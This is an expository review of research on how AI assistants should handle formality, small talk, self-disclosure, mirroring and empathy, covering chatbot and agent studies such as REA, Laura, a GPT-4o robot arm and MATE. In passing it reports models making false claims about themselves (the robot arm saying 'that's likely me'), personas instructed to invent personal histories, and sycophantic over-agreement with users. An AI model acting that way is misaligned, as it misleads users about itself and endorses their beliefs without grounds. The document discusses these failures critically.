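In *Too Informal?*, Liebrecht, Sander and van Hooijdonk (2021) tested the rule on customer-service chatbots. Their 122 participants, with an average age of 26, did three tasks with a chatbot for either a well-known furniture company or an invented one called Interiordreams.com. The informal chatbot used emoticons, capitals, "woohoo", contractions and words like "awesome".

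People felt more human contact with the informal chatbot, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and those who felt more contact rated the brand and the conversation more highly. But informality did not significantly improve either rating overall. People rated the conversation 0.26 points lower with the informal chatbot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the informal style seems to have had some drawback that offset the benefit of seeming more human.

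Knowing the brand made no significant difference, and Liebrecht and colleagues suggest that people assign different social roles to human speakers but not to chatbots. The data are too weak to support that conclusion, because each version had only 26 to 34 participants and the estimates leaned in the direction that Gretry and colleagues would predict. For the unknown brand, informality seemed less appropriate, which lowered the rating of the conversation by an estimated 0.37 points, compared with 0.06 for the known brand. A larger experiment might have confirmed the difference.

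The formal chatbots in such studies can also be unnatural. The formal version in this one asked, "Is there something to be changed about your order?", which few human shop assistants would say. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) similarly criticizes earlier studies for comparing casual chatbots with the terse wording of questionnaires. People may have preferred the casual version simply because it sounded like conversation.

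A friendly manner can also help without any slang. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) gave people one of two versions of a chatbot that helped them find their way around a map. Users were more satisfied with the friendly, supportive version than with the direct one, and it helped at least some of them complete the task. But a stranger can show this kind of warmth while still saying *Sie*.

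### Choosing between *du* and *Sie*

Suppose a user types, "Brief an Vermieterin, Heizung seit vier Tagen kaputt, bitte kurz" ("Letter to landlady, heating broken for four days, short please"). The message contains no word for "you", so the assistant has little evidence of how familiar the user wants it to be. It can put off choosing between the informal "du" and the formal "Sie" by starting with "Hier ist ein Entwurf" ("Here is a draft"), which doesn't address anyone.

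The assistant then needs to know whether the user has reported the fault. It could ask informally, "Hast du den Schaden schon gemeldet?", or formally, "Haben Sie den Schaden schon gemeldet?" It could also avoid the pronoun again by asking "Weiß die Vermieterin schon Bescheid?" ("Does the landlady know yet?"). The assistant can avoid "you" for a few sentences, but several paragraphs of advice without it would read like an instruction leaflet.

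An assistant that addresses a user in German has to choose between the informal *du* and the formal *Sie*. The system prompt may specify which to use. *Chatbots language design* (2021) recommends fitting a chatbot's language to the profession it represents while making clear that it is artificial. Without instructions, the best evidence is how the user addresses the assistant. If the user writes "Kannst du das kürzen?" ("Can you shorten that?"), replying with *du* is reasonable.

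Answering a user's *du* with *du* could still be a mistake. A master who said T to a servant did not want T in return, and some users may say *du* to a program simply because it is a program. But few people today are likely to expect such deference, and those who do can tell the assistant.

If there is no evidence, *Sie* is the better default. A user who finds it stiff can easily offer *du*, but an assistant that switches from *du* to *Sie* may seem offended. Some younger users will find an assistant that uses *Sie* old-fashioned. Whichever form the user and the assistant settle on, the letter to the landlady should use *Sie* unless the user asks otherwise. The model therefore has to decide separately, within one reply, how formal to be with the user and how formal to be on the user's behalf.

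Published tests suggest that models have tended to stay formal. In *The Honorific Effect*, Sato (2024) asked six models in Japanese to explain the conservation of momentum, and attached different forms of address to the model's name. Sato tried 14 versions, 50 times each, including no form of address, the affectionate *-chan*, and *oshishou-sama*, for a revered master. Every model averaged at least 0.96 out of 1 on a formality score based on how its sentences ended. Answers were about 4% shorter with *-chan* and about 5% longer with *hakase* ("doctor").

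So calling a model *-chan* did not make it answer like a friend. However, every version of the question ended with the same polite request, *setsumei shite kudasai* ("please explain"), so even the affectionate version combined affectionate and polite language. The question was also about physics, which tends to be explained in a textbook tone. Companies have since replaced all six models.

In *Non-Referential Functions of Language in Social Agents*, Höhn (2024) had ChatGPT play a 90-year-old fisherman at his birthday party, talking to his grandchildren, an old friend, his late wife and a visiting governor. In 30 short English dialogues, the model showed closeness mainly through endearments like "my little pirate", and distance through titles and formal words. Höhn reports no contractions or other casual grammar, but a reply to the grandson printed in the paper contains "I'm" and "could've",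 so the model may have used a somewhat wider range of informal language than the analysis suggests.

Mukherjee and colleagues examined how models refer to other people in Hindi and Bengali. They first analysed 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language and found respectful forms in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. Hindi articles were more likely to use these forms for men than for women. They then tested six language models on 1,000 people and other beings, and the models departed from the Wikipedia patterns in both languages.

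A model that departs from Wikipedia isn't necessarily wrong, since copying it would also mean copying its lower regard for women. But an assistant that discusses a user's mother in Hindi has to choose a level of respect for her in almost every sentence, and the user may resent a disrespectful verb form for her more than being addressed with the wrong form of "you".

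## Small talk and self-disclosure

An assistant that addresses a user with the formal German *Sie* can still ask how their weekend was. That question is relational talk, which mainly serves to build or maintain a relationship. Small talk is the best-known kind. Self-disclosure, or telling another person something about oneself, turns small talk into acquaintance. An assistant can easily produce both, but it has had no weekend to tell the user about.

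### What small talk does between people

In 1923 the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski used the term "phatic communion" for speech that creates "ties of union" between people regardless of what the words mean. In a 2003 doctoral thesis, Bickmore gives the example of one stranger saying "Lovely day" to another. The remark would have much the same effect in most weather, and a speaker with a warm smile could replace "day" with almost any short noise.

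The linguist Klaus Schneider found that small talk follows a pattern. It starts with a question and an answer, followed by a remark that echoes or confirms the answer, and then as many "idling" remarks as the speakers like. In one of his examples, one person says it's a nice morning, the other says it's very pleasant, the first agrees that it really is, and the second says "Mhm". They have exchanged no information, but each has approved of what the other said, which serves positive face. Speakers stick to safe topics, usually starting with something they can both see, then moving outwards to subjects like the economy or inwards to their own lives.

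Small talk can also help with the task itself. Cassell and Bickmore transcribe a real interview in which an estate agent noticed from two clients' names that they were related and guessed that it was by marriage. The clients, who were newlyweds, volunteered that they were expecting a baby. The agent congratulated them, asked whether it was a boy or a girl and when it was due, and then asked, "You want the house before the child?" From this conversation, the agent learned how big a house they needed and how soon.

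According to research by Christine Cheepen that Cassell and Bickmore cite, only the senior person in a formal meeting between unequals, such as a job interview, may introduce small talk once business is under way. If the same convention applies to assistants, an assistant may join in when a user halfway through a spreadsheet starts talking about football, but it shouldn't change the subject itself.

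### How disclosure deepens a relationship

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, explains how strangers become close by exchanging information about themselves. The exchange grows in breadth, as they cover more topics, and in depth, as the topics become more private. People also tend to reciprocate a disclosure with one on a similar subject and at a similar depth. If a colleague mentions a bad back, for example, you are more likely to bring up your bad knee than your divorce.

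People like those who confide in them, and they also confide more in those they like, so the link between disclosure and liking doesn't show which comes first. Disclosure also builds trust because telling someone a secret shows that you expect them to treat it well.

The theory describes the direction relationships usually take, but not how quickly they develop. Bickmore notes that researchers have largely lost faith in models with a fixed series of stages, because real couples and friends don't move through the stages in order. The theory still explains why a stranger who asks about your bank balance gives offence, when the same question would be ordinary between people who had already told each other a lot.

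### REA, an estate agent that chats before asking about money

At the MIT Media Lab, Bickmore and Cassell built REA (short for "Real Estate Agent"), a life-sized animated woman on a large screen who interviewed people about the home they wanted and then showed them virtual homes. They chose this job for her because an estate agent has to ask near-strangers about money.

Following Svennevig, Cassell and Bickmore describe a relationship along four dimensions. Two of them are power and familiarity, in their narrow sense of what two people have disclosed to each other. The others are solidarity, which here means like-mindedness, and affect, which is how much the two like each other. The software tracked only familiarity, which it split into depth and breadth, and solidarity. Each had a score between 0 and 1:

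- Depth = privacy of the most private topic raised so far ÷ privacy of the most private topic available
- Breadth = number of topics raised so far ÷ number of topics available
- Solidarity = number of remarks REA has made ÷ number of remarks available

These are crude measures. REA could not tell whether a user shared its supposed values, so the solidarity score was a count of remarks, on the grounds that people who talk more often tend to feel more alike. No score could fall. Merely asking an intrusive question raised the depth score, and after many of REA's chatty remarks the software ignored what the user said and registered only that they had answered. A user who replied "Stop wasting my time" would have counted as a little closer than before. Cassell and Bickmore defend this by arguing that a lot of human small talk works in much the same way, with timing mattering more than content.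 That may be true of replies like "Mhm", but the content matters when the user is complaining.

REA's planner chose the next remark by scoring every possible remark. A remark scored higher if it helped to find out what the user needed, followed from the current topic, or concerned something the user was bound to know about, such as the weather. It scored lower if it was likely to threaten the user's face. Each topic also required a minimum closeness between REA and the user. When a question was too private to ask yet, the planner passed some of its score to remarks that would bring them close enough. REA could therefore talk about the weather to prepare for asking "What can you afford?"

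Bickmore's thesis prints the resulting conversation, with the scores at the end of each stage:

| Stage | What REA talks about | Depth | Breadth | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | The weather, life in Boston, how expensive the city has become | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Housing questions | Area, bedrooms, subway, bathrooms | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Small talk | The Media Lab, its researchers, house-hunters from MIT | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
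| Money questions | What the user can afford, the down payment | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Both rounds of small talk end with a remark that leads into the next subject. "Boston is certainly more expensive than it used to be" moves the conversation from the city to housing, and a comment about showing houses to students and staff moves it from the laboratory back to business. REA then says "Anyway" and asks about money.

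Bickmore could change this behaviour by adjusting a few weights. When he set the weight for face threats to zero and raised the weight for the task, REA asked where the user wanted to live, went straight on to what they could afford, and finished in seven remarks instead of 18. When he cut the weight for the task instead, REA asked about bedrooms and then made 12 chatty remarks in a row, including "Are you tired of demos yet?", before it got to the budget.

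### Topics that are too private or come from nowhere

Cassell and Bickmore's extension of the formula W = D + P + R adds one threat for topics too private for the relationship and another for remarks unconnected with the conversation. With the weights used for the conversation in the table, REA's version was:

Threat = 5 × (minimum closeness for the topic − current depth) + threat of the act + 2.2 × (1 − connection to the current topic)

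The first part is zero once the two speakers are close enough for the topic. The threat of the act is a fixed amount for a question, a statement or a story, and it disappears when solidarity reaches a set level. Connection is 1 if the remark shares a topic with what came just before and 0 otherwise.

Suppose "What can you afford?" needs a closeness of 0.7 and any question carries a threat of 0.5 (both numbers are invented). If REA asks it right after a first remark about the weather, when depth is still 0, the threat is 5 × 0.7 + 0.5 + 2.2 = 6.2. By the end of the second round of small talk, depth has reached 0.7, solidarity is high enough and the subject is already property, so all three parts of the threat are zero.

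The formula handles prying well. If a user wants help splitting a restaurant bill and the assistant asks whether they are in debt, the question is both too private and unrelated to the task. The formula works less well when the user's request requires private information. Someone who wants to know whether they qualify for a benefit expects to give their income, and small talk beforehand would only delay them. Cassell and Bickmore's theory allows for this because it compares a topic with what people expect from the activity as well as from the relationship, but the software's formula has no term for the activity. An assistant can make up for this by explaining why it is asking, as in "The limit depends on your income, so roughly what do you earn?"

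### What REA's small talk achieved

Bickmore and Cassell first tested REA on 18 people, mostly students, who pretended to be looking for a flat in Boston. A hidden human operator worked REA from a script so that speech recognition failures wouldn't affect the results. Some participants got only the housing questions, and others got the small talk as well. REA then showed everyone a flat at twice their stated budget and another at one and a half times their budget, whose price it described as negotiable. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire, which included a question about how much they would pay for the second flat.

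Small talk raised trust among extroverts but made no real difference to introverts. Extroverts needed small talk to trust REA as much as introverts did without it. People who often spoke up unprompted were more engaged by the version with small talk, while more passive people were more engaged by the version without it. Small talk did not change how much people were willing to pay.

Dividing 18 people by version and by personality leaves only four or five in each group, so these results needed confirmation. Cassell and Bickmore's 2003 article covers 31 participants, probably including the original 18. The result for trust held up, and there was still no effect on price. The difference in engagement between active and passive people became weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. The article also reports that participants thought REA more knowledgeable when it made small talk,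 although they learned nothing more about the flats from it. Introverts found the plain version more satisfying and felt that it knew them better. Cassell and Bickmore point out that small talk lengthened the conversation from 36 turns to 48, so some of its effects could have come from spending more time with REA.

A further round brought the total to 58 people, some of whom talked to REA by telephone and saw only the flats on the screen. This time small talk affected extroverts' trust only when REA was visible. Bickmore suggests a different explanation for the original finding. On screen, REA stood stiffly, rarely smiled and kept looking away, which made it seem introverted. People tend to trust a character like themselves, so a REA that looked introverted and skipped the small talk may have appealed to introverts and put off extroverts. If so, the experiment is better evidence that matching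 personalities builds trust than that small talk does.

Over the telephone, small talk made the conversation less tedious and left people feeling better understood, but on screen it had the opposite effects. The telephone results are probably the better guide for a text assistant, which has no stiff posture to contradict its friendly words. They are still not a strong guide, because the analysis compared dozens of ratings across four factors, which is bound to produce some differences by chance, and the result for trust was just short of significance.

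In interviews afterwards, one participant said she liked REA's grumbling about Boston rents because "it sounds like she's on your side". Another felt queasy about the chat and said "it just seems so insincere to have a machine acting like your buddy." A third thought it a bit contrived, but then decided that small talk between people is contrived too. Several complained that REA hadn't understood what they wanted, and Bickmore concluded that friendliness can't make up for incompetence.

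### When a computer confides first

REA's chat never became intimate, so it tested social penetration theory only at low levels of disclosure. Youngme Moon's 1998 experiment went further by having a computer trade increasingly personal disclosures with its users. According to Bickmore and Cassell, the users confided more, became more likely to buy, and rated the computer as more attractive.

Two differences may explain why Moon's computer affected purchases when REA had no effect on price. REA's participants were spending imaginary money on cartoon flats, and REA told its stories regardless of what the user had said, whereas Moon's computer took turns, as the theory requires. Moon's computer also used only text, which makes it more like a present-day assistant than REA was. The result suggests that reciprocal disclosure is the more powerful of the two techniques, so developers should be slower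 to use it. Whether using it is manipulation depends on what the developer wants the information for.

### A month with an exercise adviser

Because relationships take longer than a five-minute interview to develop, Bickmore built Laura, an animated exercise adviser that talked to people on their home computers every day for a month. Users chose their replies from menus. Bickmore's *Unspoken Rules of Spoken Interaction* describes a friendly version that made small talk and jokes, expressed sympathy, used the person's name, appeared happy to see them, talked about their relationship, and referred to past and future conversations. A plain version gave the same exercise advice without any of this.

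Research on people gave good support for Laura's references to the past. Bickmore cites a study by Sally Planalp in which observers could tell conversations between friends from those between acquaintances, largely because friends shared knowledge and talked about things they had done together.

Thirty-three people used the friendly version, 27 the plain one, and 31 the same exercise programme with no character at all. The friendly version led to a better relationship on several measures:

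| Measure | Plain Laura | Friendly Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional bond on day 27 (1 to 7) | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking for Laura (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Wish to go on working with Laura (1 to 4) | 2.04 | 2.52 |
| Chose a sentimental goodbye | 35% | 69% |

Participants could say goodbye with either "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" or "Bye." Twice as many chose the sentimental goodbye after a month with the friendly version as with the other version. This is more persuasive than a questionnaire score because nobody had asked them to rate anything.

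But they did not exercise more, which was disappointing because in psychotherapy a stronger bond between therapist and patient goes with better results. One possible reason is that 54 of the 91 people were already active for more than half an hour a day at the start, which left little room for improvement. However, friendliness made no difference to exercise among the least active participants either. Laura may still have helped a little, since people with either version increased their number of active days faster than people with none. This means that users' affection for an assistant is poor evidence that it is helping them.

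The experiment can't show how much of the affection came from small talk, because the friendly version differed from the plain one in many ways. It did show that most users found Laura's script repetitive, even though it had almost 1,000 steps, most with several alternative wordings. One user remarked that if you tell someone the same thing every time, they eventually conclude that you don't care about them. A language model can vary its wording endlessly, but a user may still notice that every conversation opens with a cheerful question about their day.

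### A robot arm that keeps asking questions

Language models have removed the main limitation of REA and Laura, which couldn't respond properly to whatever people chose to say. In *See You Later, Alligator*, Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a faceless industrial robot arm that fetched pipes while a person assembled them into a structure. The robot spoke only about the pipes with 29 participants, and with another 29 it also made small talk, partly about an interest they had named beforehand.

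People who got the small talk felt much more rapport with the robot. All of them responded to it, answering 87% of the robot's questions overall, and nineteen kept chatting after asking for the last pipe. The small-talk group also took longer to finish but spent no more time working, so the extra minutes were pauses. Small talk didn't significantly reduce boredom or make people keener to work with the robot again.

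The robot asked an average of 29 questions per person, even though it started a new topic only after every second request for a pipe. One participant complained that "it would just keep shooting questions", and another felt bad about stopping it once the task was done. The software always waited for the user to end the conversation, which helps explain the guilt. Between people, either side can let small talk lapse. If a system answers every remark with another question, the user has to be rude to end the conversation. An assistant can avoid this by sometimes ending on a statement.

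The participants were mostly students and university staff who had not expected a robot arm to talk, and some said they kept going out of curiosity. They might have responded differently in a second week on the same assembly line. Pineda and colleagues also point out that customs vary, since Germans, for example, may take "How are you?" as a real question.

### What an assistant can truthfully disclose

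One participant asked the robot arm whether it was the robot they saw when they walked past a nearby building. "Yes, that's likely me," it replied, though it had no idea where it was. Its instructions included some fun facts about itself and a direction to generate more. Small talk leads a model into lying this way because people tolerate loose remarks about things like the weather, and a model that has learned from human conversation can be just as loose about its own life, where a listener may take it seriously.

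REA's human-written script shows that an assistant can make small talk about itself without making false claims. In one published conversation, REA falsely claims to have been so exhausted at a sponsors' meeting that it nearly lost its voice. But it also says, "Sorry about my voice, this is some engineer's idea of natural sounding." That remark is true, mildly funny and about REA itself, as is its complaint in the longer conversation that it has spent its whole life inside one room.

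Laura admitted to being limited to its box on the screen, but one user wished that it would "imitate a real person's life", both to serve as a role model and to make the conversation richer. The wish is understandable, since people enjoy fictional characters. But unlike someone who asks an assistant to play a character with a family, a user who asks for help with a letter has not agreed to a fiction.

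An assistant can truthfully disclose a limitation that affects the work ("I can't open that link, so I'm going by what you pasted") or a mistake ("I misread the date in your first message"). If it has a memory, it can also mention shared history, as Laura did: "Last week you were waiting for a plumber. Did one come?" Statements about inner states have weaker support. Nobody can yet establish whether a model enjoys anything, so neither the assistant nor its developer can support a claim like "I loved working on this with you."

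True disclosures from an assistant still don't mean what they do between people. A friend who admits a failing shows trust by taking a risk, but an assistant risks nothing by admitting that it can't open a link. Moon's results suggest that people may confide in return anyway, so the useful test of a disclosure is whether it would be worth making if the user told the assistant nothing back. An invented childhood fails this test, but the remark about the link passes because the user needs to know that the assistant can't open it.

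Often the assistant doesn't need to disclose anything, because it can take an interest in what the other person has brought up, as the human estate agent did. Suppose Sam, whose heating failed, comes back on Monday to finish the letter and begins by asking how the assistant's weekend was. Explaining the nature of language models would be too much for such a casual question, and a story about a hike would be a lie. The assistant can say, "Much like my Tuesdays. How was yours?", which is true enough and returns the courtesy. If Sam says it was fine apart from the cold, the assistant can reply, "Still no heating? Then the letter should say a week, not four days."

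## Mirroring the user's emotions and style

Mirroring means matching the user's emotion, wording or style. If a user types "heating STILL off, losing my mind lol", an assistant could mirror them by replying in the same hurried lower case, or it could reply formally. People mirror each other constantly, often without noticing, and it affects how close they feel.

### Why people start to sound like each other

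Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and others have developed over about fifty years, explains how people adjust the way they talk in response to one another. Convergence means moving towards the other person's way of talking, and divergence means moving away from it. Giles, Coupland and Coupland's *Communication, context, and consequence* lists studies of convergence in behaviours ranging from speaking speed to jokes and posture. A travel agent's pronunciation shifted towards that of each client, and John Dean, a witness in the Watergate hearings, used more or less formal words depending on which senator was questioning him.

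An experiment in Wales shows divergence. People learning Welsh answered survey questions from a man with a very English accent. When he asked why they were bothering with a "dying language with a dismal future", their Welsh accents grew broader. One woman was silent for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude Welsh verb into the microphone.

The main principle in *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) is that people tend to converge when they want to reduce social distance and diverge when they want to increase it. Giles and colleagues attribute much convergence to a wish for approval. Power also affects who adapts. In Taiwan, salespeople adapted their language to customers more than customers adapted to them, because the customers had the money. An assistant is in much the same position as a salesperson, so users will probably expect it to do most of the adjusting.

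Speakers can also adjust too much. They adjust to the person they believe they are talking to, and that belief may be a stereotype. Some nurses used baby talk with elderly people in institutions, regardless of the residents' abilities. Residents who could look after themselves found it demeaning, although some who were much less able found it comforting. An assistant would make the same mistake if it explained a tax form as if to a child because the user had made two spelling errors.

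Giles and Gardikiotis define over-accommodation as adjusting to someone more than that person wants. They also cite research in which people preferred social robots that adjusted too much over ones that adjusted too little, perhaps because the former at least seemed to be trying. This preference may not extend to emotion, where too much effort can seem insincere.

A speaker can match a listener's style without agreeing with them. In Montreal in the 1970s, French Canadian shoppers sometimes told an English-speaking shop assistant, in fluent English, that they wanted to be served by someone who spoke French. Similarly, an AI assistant can match a user's casual tone and still tell them that they are wrong.

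### Four replies to one upset message

Suppose a user writes, "My manager gave my project to Priya and I found out from the group chat. I've been crying in the toilets. He obviously wants me gone. Help me write to him." An assistant can do four different things with the feeling in this message before it gets to the draft:

1. Name it: "That sounds really upsetting."
2. Say that it understands it: "I understand why this hurts. It was your project, and you found out from a group chat."
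3. Claim to share it: "I'm heartbroken for you, and honestly I'm furious with him."
4. Endorse the belief behind it: "You're right, he wants you gone. Let's tell him you know what he's doing."

Naming the user's feeling adds very little closeness, and a colleague who barely knows them could do it. The main risk is naming the wrong feeling, such as telling an angry person that they sound sad.

When the assistant says it understands, it adds a little more closeness, because it has to show that it paid attention. Whether the claim is true depends on what "understand" means. The assistant can identify why the news hurt, as its mention of the group chat shows. "I know exactly how you feel" would claim much more, without evidence.

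Claiming to share the user's feelings is a bigger step towards closeness. It is also dishonest, since nobody can show that the assistant feels fury or heartbreak. Some users may enjoy the companionship, but such claims could also encourage emotional dependence.

Endorsing the belief can do the most damage. The manager may want the user gone, or he may have had an ordinary reason for moving the project and handled it badly. The assistant has heard only one side, and its draft could lead the user to accuse the person who controls their job. Even a formal statement such as "The evidence indicates that your manager intends to remove you" would be just as reckless. Making the assistant less affectionate would therefore not necessarily solve this problem, though a model trained for warmth may be more prone to it when the user is sad.

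A better reply would sympathize with the user, address the belief separately, and give the manager a question he can answer: "Finding out from a group chat must have hurt. He may want you gone, but one reassigned project doesn't show that, so in this draft you ask him why he moved it."

### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Understanding and sharing correspond roughly to cognitive and affective empathy, which Kadambi and colleagues varied separately for 57 of their 115 participants. Each person asked the model about one subject, which was biology, nineteenth-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. Each kind of empathy had the same three levels as warmth and competence, and each person had two exchanges with every combination. Going from minimal to maximal had these effects on seven-point ratings:

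| Rating | More cognitive empathy | More affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.87 | no significant effect |
| Trust | +0.50 | no significant effect |
| Human-likeness | +0.37 | +0.49 |
| Closeness to the AI | +0.24 | +0.27 |

Cognitive empathy made people feel almost as close to the model as affective empathy did, and also made the model seem more useful and trustworthy. On these figures, an assistant loses very little closeness by showing that it understands a feeling without claiming to share it.

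However, the two kinds of empathy were hard to separate. Telling the model to show more affective empathy raised participants' ratings of how well it took their perspective by 0.46, while telling it to show more cognitive empathy raised them by only 0.31. Also, 28 of the 57 participants were asking about biology or history, which seldom involve a feeling to understand or share.

People may interpret friendliness alone as shared feeling. Among the 58 participants who experienced different levels of warmth and competence, going from minimal to maximal warmth raised the impression that the model shared their feelings by 1.68 points. In the empathy group, the instruction to share feelings raised it by only 0.90 points. A very friendly assistant may therefore seem to claim emotions it never mentions.

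The subject of the conversation affected closeness as well. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed relationships or their lifestyle rated closeness at 2.51 on average, compared with 1.68 for those who discussed biology or history. Trust did not differ significantly. A tone that seems pleasant in a history lesson may therefore seem more intimate when the user is talking about a marriage.

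Kadambi and colleagues also noticed that a very friendly but incompetent model seemed less human and more frustrating, which they connect with sycophancy. That is plausible, but they found no significant interaction between warmth and competence in their test for human-likeness, so the claim needs better evidence.

### How empathy fails over a long conversation

A sympathetic phrase that works at first may sound hollow when repeated. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied this by having young Koreans talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about 45 minutes. The conversation followed 33 questions from a procedure that psychologists use to make strangers feel close. The first asks whom you would like as a dinner guest, and later ones ask about your most terrible memory and when you last cried in front of someone.

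The participant and the model both answered every question. The researchers told the model to act as a fellow participant and to disclose as much as each stage called for, so it had to invent a personal history. After every 11 questions, participants rated how close they felt to the model, and at the end the researchers interviewed them.

The researchers also varied how similar the model's persona was to the participant. Each participant first answered 17 questions about their personality, values and interests. A "fit" persona had the same answers, an "unfit" one had the opposite answers, and a neutral one had the midpoint of every scale.

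The first study used GPT-4o's ordinary replies with 29 people. One participant wrote that staying at home during the COVID pandemic had left them depressed, and that the time off afterwards had been difficult too. The model gave a reply that could have suited a much happier account. It said the participant had had "quite a range of experiences" and that it was glad they were enjoying their club activities now, then asked whether to move on to the next question.

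Hong and colleagues call this failure "disclosure-insensitive miscalibration", meaning that the model offers the same sympathy however much the user has revealed. One participant complained that it picked out keywords and returned "generic, surface-level empathy statements", and noticed that nearly every reply ended by suggesting the next question. Closeness still rose at every stage, which suggests that confiding in a model can make people feel closer to it even when it responds poorly.

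In the second study, which had 53 new participants, the model revised each reply before sending it. Its instructions were to use the informal Korean "you" or leave the subject out, to avoid asking for the participant's opinion, and to offer advice or empathy only when the participant's concern fitted its persona. The last rule was meant to prevent indiscriminate sympathy.

The revision seemed to work at first. After the first stage, closeness averaged 2.87 on a seven-point scale, against 2.26 in the first study, and some people were surprised at how human the model seemed. By the third stage, the difference was no longer significant, and some participants found the model too cheerful. One called it "almost too inhumanly positive", and another compared it to Joy from the film *Inside Out*. Among people whose persona matched their own answers, 10 out of 16 complained of this kind of excess,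 compared with one out of 13 in the first study.

Hong and colleagues call this second failure "agreement-skewed miscalibration". Their explanation is that a persona with the user's own traits and values has something in common with most of the user's worries, so the rule that was supposed to limit empathy allowed it nearly every time. They don't claim that similarity causes agreement by itself. The researchers also counted certain words and symbols in the replies:

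| Kind of marker | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Formal | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| Agreement, matching persona | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Agreement, opposite persona | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Hong and colleagues stress that agreement roughly doubled with a matching persona and rose by only a quarter with an opposite one. But agreement ended at the same level with both personas, so the counts don't explain why the complaints came mostly from people with a matching persona. The keyword list may have been too crude. When human readers checked a sample, they found agreement in 51 replies that the list had missed, and they often disagreed about what counted as agreement.

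In *MATE*, Hong and colleagues mainly argue that tone, agreement and specificity (how closely a reply deals with what the user said) have to be calibrated separately, because improving one can make another worse. Their revision made the model's tone more natural, but it also increased agreement. A developer who checked only whether the model sounded more human, or who stopped measuring after the first stage, would have called the revision a success.

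Scoring each reply separately for empathy would not have revealed the problem either. When the researchers applied an existing automatic measure to conversations from the second study, the median score was practically the same for the 20 people who had found the empathy hollow or excessive (0.303) and for nine who had found it well judged (0.313). Casual wording can also hide excessive agreement by making it sound like ordinary conversation.

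In Hong and colleagues' example of a well-judged reply, a participant says they have no time to enjoy things these days. The model answers, "Yeah, I get that", and adds that free time is hard to find in a busy period. The reply is casual and specific, but the model agrees only that busy people have little time. When the user hasn't said enough to justify more agreement, Hong and colleagues recommend paraphrasing accurately or asking a clarifying question. Their own instructions discouraged questions, which may have left the model with little to offer except encouragement.

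Nobody can tell which instruction caused the excess, because the two studies used different people and the revision combined several instructions. The participants were also all young Koreans talking to one model. The first failure is better supported, since it appeared in ordinary replies without the revision.

### Matching the way a user talks

Developers tried automatic mirroring before the current generation of language models. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) describes a voice agent that tracked a user's last five remarks, measuring their length, repetition and use of pronouns, along with the speed, pitch and loudness of the voice. The agent then chose whichever of ten possible replies was closest to the user's wording and adjusted its own voice to match the user's.

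Fifteen people talked to this agent for about 18 minutes, and another 15 talked to a version that didn't match them. Overall, matching made no significant difference to trust or to how people rated the conversation. People with a "high consideration" style, who pause more and leave others room to speak, trusted the matching agent more (4.56 against 3.6), but that result compares nine people with five. People who talk fast and overlap with others trusted both versions about equally. The agent also sometimes interrupted people, which could have hidden any subtler effect.

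Hoegen and colleagues warn that mirroring can make a bad conversation worse. If an agent's answers frustrate the user and it mirrors that frustration, the frustration may escalate. They also cite research on text chat between people, which found that partners who trusted each other repeated more of each other's words, but that sharing negative words was associated with lower trust. An assistant should therefore be selective about what it mirrors. If a user writes, "no. wrong again. just the date", the assistant can match the user's brevity without the irritation by answering, "Sorry, 14 March."

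*Mind the Style*, from February 2026, tested fixed styles instead of mirroring. Derner and colleagues asked 470 people in the United States to imagine that they had arrived in a foreign capital without their phone or documents and had to find their embassy on a map. Of these, 155 got directions from a friendly chatbot called NAVI, 157 from a direct version of it, and 158 from written instructions alone. Both versions of NAVI used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and followed the same route.

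| Measure | Friendly NAVI | Direct NAVI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation (19 to 133) | 101.9 | 95.9 |
| Found the embassy | 76% | 62% |

The difference in success is large for a change of manner, but the researchers also gave the two versions different instructions about helping. They told the friendly version to repeat the directions patiently if the user got confused and to make sure the user understood, and the direct version to be curt and not to suggest any follow-up. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from extra help, which a formal assistant could give just as well. Participants didn't rate the friendly version as significantly more helpful, even though more of them succeeded with it.

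People with the written instructions did best. Derner and colleagues suggest that conversation adds work when a simple list would do. The chatbots were also at a disadvantage because they gave useful details, such as which of several churches was the right one, only when the user asked, whereas the list included them. Even so, a user who needs directions may be better off with a plain list than with a charming chatbot.

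Derner and colleagues also checked whether users adapted to NAVI. People who talked to the friendly version didn't write longer or noticeably friendlier messages. There were some links between the kinds of words NAVI and the users chose, such as numbers, but a task full of street blocks and buildings could explain much of that. So in short exchanges, an assistant can probably assume that the user's style isn't a response to its own tone. That makes the style better evidence of what the user might like in return, although someone who writes curtly may just be in a hurry.

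### When people know that the sympathy comes from an AI

People judge sympathy by its source as well as its wording. According to *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent research, people rate AI-written messages as more empathic than human-written ones, but they rate a message as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it. They also tend to prefer human empathy even when they rated the AI's more highly. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most earlier experiments assigned people to a human or an AI, whereas in ordinary life people choose where to look for comfort.

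The largest body of evidence for the discount is in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, for which Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people. According to a 2025 summary by the Hebrew University Psychology Department, participants rated identical AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* adds that participants would even wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

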